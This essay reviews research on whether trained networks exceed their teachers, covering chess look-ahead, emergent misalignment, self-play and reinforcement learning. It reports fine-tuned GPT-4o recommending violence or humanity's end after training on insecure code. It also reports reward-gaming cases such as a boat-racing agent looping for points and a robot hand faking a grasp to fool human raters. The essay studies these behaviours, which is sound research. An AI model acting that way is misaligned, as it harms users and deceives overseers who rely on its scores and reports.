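A model trained on a narrow task can still learn to do it in a way that nobody designed. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. They found that its internal activity recorded which squares held which pieces, and that changing this record changed the moves it predicted.

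*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters. The researchers ran it without search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. To find positions that call for calculation, they collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not.

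Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original run to measure how much the network's choice of move depended on it. The choice depended heavily on three squares: the altered square, the square the first move leads to, and the square where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. On average, disrupting the activity at that last square in one of the later layers had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The group also trained a probe to read the player's next move from the network's activity, with 92% accuracy.

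*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines of play. How much it does so varies greatly by position.

This mechanism is surprising, since the developers built no search into the network and the training labels contain only the result of a search. But it isn't an unknown capability, because the network's playing strength was already known from its games, and look-ahead helps explain that strength without adding to it.

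The discovery would be more worrying if the mechanism could also plan outside chess, but there is little sign that it can. Jenner and colleagues found that the network analyses future moves partly through components that follow the movements of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Components this specific are unlikely to be of much use outside chess. A student that had to look ahead in hundreds of different games might learn a more general mechanism, but it would no longer be training on a single task.

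A network can look ahead normally and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They studied 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the network chose the correct move at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers shifted towards safer play, and about 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

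This slightly complicates the distinction between mechanism and capability. A network can contain a better answer than the one it gives, and someone with access to its internals can sometimes extract it. Tests of the network's ordinary play would then underestimate what it could do. In this case, the hidden ability was solving more chess puzzles, so the network may be stronger at chess than expected, but this isn't evidence about whether it can do other tasks.

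### Students that already have broad abilities

The ChessBench students were trained from scratch. Developers more often fine-tune a language model, which means taking one that has already learned from a huge amount of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuning may cover a single narrow task with an oracle for the labels, but the student starts with what it learned from the text.

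In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. When they then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued that humanity should be wiped out. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

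How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Even 6% is a large change for a model whose only new training was in writing bad code.

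The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, but avoiding RL does not prevent the effect, since supervised fine-tuning also caused it.

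Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Several that became more active seemed to represent characters with bad intentions. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

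Their explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to represent such characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made it more likely to act like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives further support. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with similar features in other models, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. If this account is right, a student that had only ever seen chess positions could not become misaligned in the same way, because it would not have learned to represent villains.

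Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they fine-tuned on insecure code showed it with both random seeds. These were the two largest instruction-trained models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The effect tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the improvement on the task.

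Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a wider comparison, with eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and giving dangerous information, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model misbehaved at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

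(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model here had 70 billion parameters and most of the training data was not insecure code. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the lowest-scoring model barely changed because their fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

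Their results also show that measured misalignment can depend heavily on the test. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, but their score for discrimination was 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the phenomenon. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the effect was sensitive to details of the data such as answer length. A few good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models almost at once, but when the researchers evened out the answer lengths, they found that much of the apparent cure had come from the difference in length.

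The effect is therefore real in some models but fragile in many. It is a kind of surprise in breadth, since the developers trained on one narrow task and changed the model's behaviour far outside it. But the training mainly changed what the model tends to do, not what it is able to do. GPT-4o could already write a convincing villain if asked. Domingues and colleagues tested their eight models on science questions, mathematics and following instructions before and after fine-tuning, and none became noticeably more capable. The average score moved by less than two percentage points in six of the models and fell by about six points in the other two.

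By the definition used here, emergent misalignment is not an unknown capability, so it does not strictly contradict Premise 3. But it greatly weakens the reassurance that people might take from the premise. The students in these experiments copied their oracle's bad answers, as expected under the ceiling, yet their developers would not have guessed how they would behave on other subjects.

A good oracle reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that an oracle which deliberately gives bad answers isn't a strong one, and the results with correct answers are mostly reassuring. But Schreiber and Goldstein note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model somewhat less safe, and Domingues and colleagues cite cases in which unusual but innocent data, such as statements of aesthetic preference, caused emergent misalignment.

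For Premise 3, the model's starting point matters more than the quality of the labels. A large language model fine-tuned on ChessBench might play chess no better than Stockfish, but it would probably keep most of its earlier abilities, including any that nobody had yet discovered.

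## Self-play

Stockfish's labels for ChessBench did not change as the student improved, so the oracle's rating of about 2711 was a fixed ceiling. In self-play, which Ruoss and colleagues contrast with their method, the labels come from the student's own games and improve as the student does. Self-play has produced some of the clearest cases of programs going beyond what any person knew about a task.

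### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

Go is a two-player board game in which whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by training on thousands of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped that step and learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe it in *AlphaGo Zero* as becoming "its own teacher".

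AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win). Training repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. Along the way, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the program includes that estimate in the running average for every move on the path. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π(a).
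2. **Play.** The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the result, z.
3. **Learning.** Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The last term discourages large weights, and the constant c determines how strongly.

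Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, and its simulations are split 20%, 70% and 10% among the three moves. The middle term is 1.18, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network had also predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

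According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), each round of AlphaGo Zero's training used 25,000 games. The new network then played 400 games against the old one and replaced it only if it won at least 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped this test and continually updated a single network, with 800 simulations for each move.

### A ceiling that rises

The middle term of the loss is the cross-entropy used in behaviour cloning, with the search policy π as the label. Within a single round, the network is therefore trained by supervised learning with the search as its oracle, and the search's strength limits the network's as usual. But the next search uses the improved network, so the next oracle is stronger.

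Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the same idea for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. They write that progress depends on the strength of the improved expert, which sets an upper bound on the next student, and on the quality of the imitation, which determines how close the student gets to that bound. Without the step that improves the expert, one version of their method would be DAgger, in which a fixed oracle labels the situations the student reaches.

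Suppose that search makes any network 200 Elo stronger and that each new student captures half of that gain. Each round then adds 100 points, so the tenth student is 1,000 points stronger than the original network, even though no student outplayed the oracle it learned from. The gain from search usually shrinks as play improves, so a real program's progress would slow.

Anthony and colleagues also tested whether an oracle's full distribution over moves makes a better label than its chosen move, which Ruoss and colleagues suspected but did not test. Two Hex students predicted the oracle's move about equally well, but the one trained on the distribution was about 50 Elo stronger than the one trained on the chosen move.

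The loop still depends on something outside the student, the rules that decide who won. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) shows how important this is with QZero, a Go network trained by self-play without any search. QZero's label for a move comes mostly from its own estimate of the position that follows, and those estimates are meaningless at the start of training. In three attempts to train it this way from the beginning, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. When Liu and Wang began by training it on the results of finished games, it started learning in all three attempts.

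After five months of self-play without search on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. The first AlphaGo's network, playing without search, was rated about 2,200. QZero was still improving steadily, so search isn't essential to self-play, although it may make learning faster.

### Adding search to a finished student

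Search can also strengthen a student whose oracle never changed. In the Hex experiments that tested this, the oracle was a tree search with no network that ran 10,000 simulations per move, and the student was a network that learned to imitate it. Without search, the student won 87 of 162 games against the oracle, about what we would expect from two equal players.

Anthony and colleagues then used the student's move probabilities to guide the same kind of search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original oracle, a lead of about 600 Elo. Running the student network doubled the search time, but extra time alone could not explain the result. With twice as many simulations, the original search won only 56% of games against its normal version.

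This student stopped at about its oracle's level, as Premise 2 predicts, and then contributed to a much stronger player without any more training. Unlike the oracle, the student had learned to recognize promising moves, but it lacked the oracle's ability to search.

Search makes an even larger difference in Go. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 on its own, below the roughly 3,600 to 3,800 typical of top professionals, and 5,185 with search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives similar figures for KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play. KataGo's network alone was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With a search of 512 simulations per move, its estimated rating was about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player.

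In the ChessBench tournament, search raised Leela's rating by 440 points, from 2418 to 2858. If search helped the largest ChessBench student as much, the student's rating would rise from 2299 to 2739, slightly above its oracle's 2711. This is a rough estimate, and the student might gain less because Leela's developers designed its networks to work with search.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on several board games, using Stockfish's evaluations for chess, and then added search. With search, the system reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster might. This is an impressive improvement on the model alone, but full-strength Stockfish is far better than any grandmaster.

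Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small, fast neural network. The Stockfish project credits Leela Chess Zero, which was trained by self-play, with providing data to train its later networks. Stockfish's network evaluates positions less accurately than Leela's much larger one, but Stockfish can examine far more positions in the same time. (In 2017, before it used a network, it examined about 70 million per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.) With this larger search, Stockfish has usually finished ahead of Leela in recent computer championships.

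The ChessBench students learned from Stockfish 16, which is one of these later versions and so was partly a product of self-play. Some of the students' skill therefore probably originated in self-play, even though the impact statement contrasts self-play with the paper's supervised method.

Adding search is a bigger problem for the safety argument than the small gains from smoothing out an oracle's errors. Premise 2 describes the trained network, but anyone with a copy can add a search program to it. A developer who tested only the network would underestimate what others could do with it. This hardly matters in chess, where stronger engines are already available, but it would matter more in a domain where the network was the first fast and accurate way to evaluate positions or designs.

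Search needs a way to work out what would happen after each action. In a board game, the rules determine this exactly. A student that advises on business strategy has no exact simulator, so it would have to look ahead using predictions that might be wrong.

### Learning from people and learning from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero study comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two ways of training. One network learned from about 30 million positions in games by strong players on the KGS Go server, and another of the same type learned by self-play. Both used the same search when they played. The figures below are approximate and come from *Neural Networks for Chess*.

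| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, with search | 3,500 | Over 4,000 |
| Expert human moves predicted correctly | 53% | 49% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who won | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The network trained on human games was ahead for roughly the first 20 hours, but it stopped improving after about 40. By the end, the self-play network led by more than 500 points, which means an expected score of about 95%. It was worse at predicting experts' moves, presumably because it often preferred a better move. But although it hadn't trained on any of the experts' games, it predicted their winners more accurately.

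These results fit the earlier analysis of copied actions. Even so, when combined with search, the network trained on human games played nearly as well as top professionals, and probably better than most of the people it had learned from.

The comparison does not show that self-play is better than a strong oracle, because the human players were much weaker than the program that self-play eventually produced, and their supply of games was fixed. Testing the contrast in the impact statement would require replacing the human players with a superhuman engine. *Neural Networks for Chess* points out that DeepMind made its thorough comparison only for Go, and that the result might differ for chess, which has much larger collections of human games.

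*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports ratings for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, before and after reinforcement learning. After supervised training on recordings of human games, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's own scale, above 84% of players. It then learned by playing in a league of its current and past versions, some of which trained specifically to exploit the others' weaknesses. Its final ratings were 5,835, 6,275 and 7,048 with the game's three playable races, above 99.8% of ranked players.

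The second stage took AlphaStar far beyond the average player it had imitated. But it also added a lot of computing and practice, and training still penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play. The ratings therefore measure how much self-play added to imitation, but not what self-play would have achieved alone.

### Moves and tactics nobody expected

The most famous surprise from this line of work came in March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake.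 The move turned out to be excellent and helped AlphaGo win the game.

DeepMind later said that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about one in 10,000. A student that copied human moves would therefore almost never have played it. The version of AlphaGo that played it was first trained on human games, but it also trained by self-play and used search to choose its moves.

Go players learn joseki, standard corner sequences that people have refined over many centuries. Silver recalled that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people play, then gave up some of them for sequences that nobody knew. Professionals now study and use the new sequences. AlphaZero likewise found the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own.

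The same process can produce new behaviour outside traditional games. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of simulated agents in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Nothing in the reward mentioned the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

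1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters from boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders moved the ramps out of reach or locked them in place before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes in place before building.

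Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing was possible because the simulation let an agent push a box while standing on it. The researchers had not foreseen how a seeker could use this.

A fixed oracle would probably not have produced this sequence. Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, so the task kept changing even though the rules and rewards stayed the same. If the seekers had learned by copying experts from the third stage, nothing in their training would have pushed them beyond using ramps.

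Not all of these surprises are unknown capabilities in the sense used here. DeepMind was aiming for strong Go play, and Move 37 was an unexpected example of it. Box surfing fits the definition better because nobody aimed for it or expected it, although riding simulated boxes is hardly a substantial capability.

The larger concern is the lack of warning, because the oracle for the 50th round of self-play does not exist until the 49th round ends. Developers can test each version as it appears, and Silver and Hassabis describe the improvement in each round as small. But testing helps only if developers know what to test for and are willing to pause between rounds.

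### What the rules confine

Each AlphaZero network became very good at one game without learning to play others. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with almost the same settings, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Plaat points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The chess network has only 4,672 outputs for moves and one for the value of the position.

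Premise 3 therefore holds for AlphaZero about as well as it does for the ChessBench students. In board games, the contrast in the impact statement is only about how strong the system becomes, and how surprising that strength is varies by game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo, and 91% against Elmo, the leading shogi program, a lead of about 400 Elo. Chess may have had less room for improvement, since strong players draw so many games.

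Self-play can also leave serious gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won nearly all its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. The opponent was a poor Go player in general, and human experts could learn to use the same approach.

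A likely explanation is that a program playing itself meets only the problems that its own style of play creates. If neither side can exploit a weakness, the weakness leads to no losses, and training provides no signal to correct it. AlphaStar's league included specialised opponents to try to address this problem.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured such gaps in Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a computer can calculate the best move. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. The researchers trained some programs by self-play alone and others by self-play with an extra loss that rewarded agreement with the perfect solver. They compared 60 complete games for each version with the solver's answers.

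| Game | Best moves, self-play alone | Flawless games | Best moves, with solver's labels | Flawless games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Connect Four program usually made its first mistake within a move or two of the start. In 56 positions reached by random play, it found a best move only 59% of the time. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, because the solver scores a quick win above a slow one. But in the game that Kong and colleagues plotted, the program moved back and forth between winning, drawn and losing positions, so not all of its mistakes were harmless.

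In the square Chomp games examined, the program found every winning move, but rectangular boards were much harder. Kong and colleagues suggest that when the network misjudges positions, the search gives it poor labels, and the errors carry over into the next round. The solver's labels break this cycle. In these games, a student trained by a strong fixed oracle played better than one trained by self-play, so self-play does not always produce the stronger player. The experiments were small, however, and more computing might have closed some of the gaps.

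### Self-play with language models

AlphaZero's narrow outputs limited it, but a language model can already write about almost anything. Self-play in a game played in words could therefore in principle improve its abilities far outside the game.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, tried this with a game called Adversarial Taboo. One player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it by accident, while the other tries to guess it first. A simple program can determine the winner. The researchers first trained two open models to imitate GPT-4's play, then gave each three rounds of self-play, training only on the winner's side of each game. They mixed in ordinary instruction data to preserve general abilities. The table shows each model's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

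| Stage | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| After one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| After two rounds | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| After three rounds | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Playing a word game thus slightly broadened the models' abilities, improving their answers to questions about science and logic. Each round added less than the one before. Part of the gain probably came from the instruction data, since the smaller model reached 51.2 with imitation and instruction data alone. The larger model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59.0 to 57.8. The choice of game also mattered, as training the smaller model on either of two cooperative guessing games lowered its average.

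*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) reported larger transfer a year later. Training a model with 4 billion parameters to play a simple three-card form of poker against itself improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. Training it on 25,000 expert games helped less. The model could not have learned algebra from this game, so it must have been making better use of what it already knew, perhaps by working through cases more carefully.

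Other methods have the model invent its own exercises and learn from its own answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) also calls these methods self-play. In one set of experiments it describes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics tests over three rounds, and one with 7 billion improved from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' own answers, which built up from round to round.

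A model's choice of exercises can also become too narrow. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each without examples, then scored each set by the estimated number of distinct kinds of request it contained. The most varied set scored 12, while a collection of just 175 existing examples scored 20. When they prompted a model using that whole collection, its requests scored 29. Much of the variety in self-play may therefore have to come from outside the model.

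Their survey found that most research of this kind is on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Open-ended writing has no rules that determine a winner, as Go does. In tests where length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge, language models without detailed marking instructions picked the better of two answers only about half the time.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their impact statement that language models are approaching an "AlphaGo Zero moment", and that with a variety of self-play environments they could "comprehensively surpass humans" in intelligence. This view of self-play as a source of new capabilities is consistent with the statement by Ruoss and colleagues from the same year, which recommends a different method partly because that method is less likely to produce new capabilities.

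The results from Go make this expectation reasonable for height on tasks with a reliable way to decide who has won. They provide less support for broad superiority, because AlphaGo Zero never became good at anything except Go. The experiments with language models show some transfer, but in small models that had already learned a wide range of skills from text, so they are weak evidence of what larger models could achieve. Cheng and colleagues also say they did not study whether their models had learned to cheat, bluff or use other tricks that help win the game.

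## Reinforcement learning from a reward

In self-play, the rules of a game supply the reward. In other kinds of reinforcement learning (RL), the reward can come from, for example, tests that computer code must pass, a proof checker, or people who compare two answers. Developers now use RL on most leading language models, which already have broad abilities before RL begins.

### Labels and rewards

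In supervised training, the student's loss is lowest when it gives the oracle's answer, so a better answer counts as an error. A reward only scores the answers the student produces, so with a good verifier, an answer better than the oracle's earns full reward.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual set-up for language models. Given a question x, the model writes an answer y with probability π(y|x). The verifier returns a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training tries to raise J, the average reward over all the questions and the answers that the model writes. The basic method is the policy gradient:

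∇J = E[r × ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the network's weights that makes answer y more likely, and E is the average over the model's own attempts. The model tries an answer, and training makes that answer more likely in proportion to its reward. If every answer earned the same reward, the changes would cancel out on average. Behaviour cloning uses almost the same formula, but it has no r and takes the average over the oracle's answers instead of the model's.

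That difference removes the ceiling, but also the oracle's help. Suppose only one answer earns a reward, the model gives it with probability p, and training can adjust a separate score for each answer. The push towards the right answer is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and zero when the model never gives that answer, because a reward can only reinforce answers the model has tried. With a label from the oracle, the push is 1 − p, which is strongest when the model is furthest from the right answer, so the model can learn an answer it would never have tried.

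Whether RL removes the ceiling also depends on where the reward comes from. If a developer rewarded a chess model for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, an exact copy of Stockfish would earn the highest possible reward, so the ceiling would remain. To surpass the oracle, the model needs a verifier that can recognise a better answer than the oracle can produce.

### When checking is easier than producing

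Such verifiers exist because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof it could not have found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) argues that this gap in difficulty explains why RL works so well for fine-tuning language models.

Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then use RL to train a language model to score well with the reward model. They could instead train the language model on the preferences directly. The reward model is trained on the same data, and the language model's new attempts add no human judgements, so the indirect route can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues began with this puzzle, and they prove that under ideal conditions the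 two routes lead to the same model. One of these conditions is that the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent sets of functions.

The group trained models to write short summaries, some with a reward model and some without, using the same starting model, data and optimisation method. The models trained with a reward model won more comparisons, and their lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the group varied the amount of preference data.

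Swamy and colleagues tested five other explanations and found evidence that each was incomplete. Their own explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. RL then has to consider only the writers that score well under some simple rule. In their maze example, a network can learn to judge routes by seeing only that people prefer those that reach the exit without going through walls, but to learn to walk the maze directly, it needs examples that show the right turn at every junction.

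This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments supported the prediction. In the first, the models wrote summaries of only two words, and RL improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, RL gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a particular person's summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A verifier would have to know that person's summary to compute the score, and a model that knew the summary could copy it.

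The explanation also predicts that RL's advantage will disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would show the right choice at every step. Swamy and colleagues could not test this prediction directly, but it is relevant to ChessBench, whose students had 15 billion labels. When a strong oracle can label as much data as the developer wants, RL may add little to supervised training. RL has the most to offer on tasks where good answers are scarce but easy to check, which are also the tasks where people know least about what a very good answer would look like.

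### Unintended solutions

RL increases whatever the verifier measures, even when that differs from what the developer wanted. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and many involve this kind of mismatch.

OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But players also score points by hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. An agent trained to copy those players would have finished the race.

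Human judgement can also be a flawed verifier. In another experiment, people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip that looked closer to grasping an object. People could check a grasp more easily than they could program one, but a grasp was even easier to fake, and the hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

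Something similar happened without RL when researchers trained CycleGAN, an image-translation system, to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The loss compared the final photograph with the original. Maps don't show details such as dark spots on a white roof, but the network reproduced them in the final photograph by encoding them in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see.

The CycleGAN case suggests that the risk comes from scoring a result without specifying how to achieve it, which can happen with some losses as well as with rewards. Stockfish's labels reduce this risk because they specify the evaluation for each move, so the student cannot lower its loss by finding a clever alternative. The method that Ruoss and colleagues used would keep this advantage even if their student could outplay its oracle.

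The boat's trick, like box surfing, was an unknown capability but hardly a substantial one. But the same process might find more consequential loopholes in more important tasks.

### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

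Suppose that before RL, the base model solves each of a test's ten problems on 5% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves six of them on 80% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

| | 1 attempt | 18 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 60% | 99% |
| After RL | 48% | 60% | 60% |

The RL model looks almost ten times as good as the base model on a single attempt. Given 100 attempts, however, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the RL model still fails on four. RL has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

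Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

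A model can sometimes reach the right answer by luck, so the group read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's answers. The group concluded that the base model could already produce the kind of reasoning the RL model used.

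Distillation gave the opposite result. A small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, supervised training from a strong oracle gave the student new abilities, while RL did not, which seems to reverse the contrast in the impact statement. But the argument concerns abilities that are new to everyone, and the teacher already had the ones the student gained.

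Several studies from 2026 support Yue and colleagues:

- **Released models.** Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics. When the starting model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from whether the RL model finished in time. Otherwise, most of the gain was in reliability. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang drew new attempts or read the answers.
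- **Single words.** Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own answers to competition problems but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.
- **Repeated attempts.** *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did produce a modest improvement in reasoning, in addition to a much larger one from better formatting.

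The replies mostly come from experiments with different starting points. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL earlier in training than usual. When the model first went through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, RL only made it more reliable. When RL came straight after next-word training, it also increased the number of problems the model solved within 32 attempts. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned model had less left to discover because it had already seen the solutions.

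Training for longer also seems to help, up to a point. Yang cites a 2025 study in which prolonged RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed the RL training of a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score on a single attempt kept rising.

Other replies concern combinations of skills. A model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately may not be able to compute f(g(x)). *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that models can learn such combinations through RL, and counts them as new skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested this in an artificial symbolic setting where the researchers knew all of the model's training data. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original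 model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

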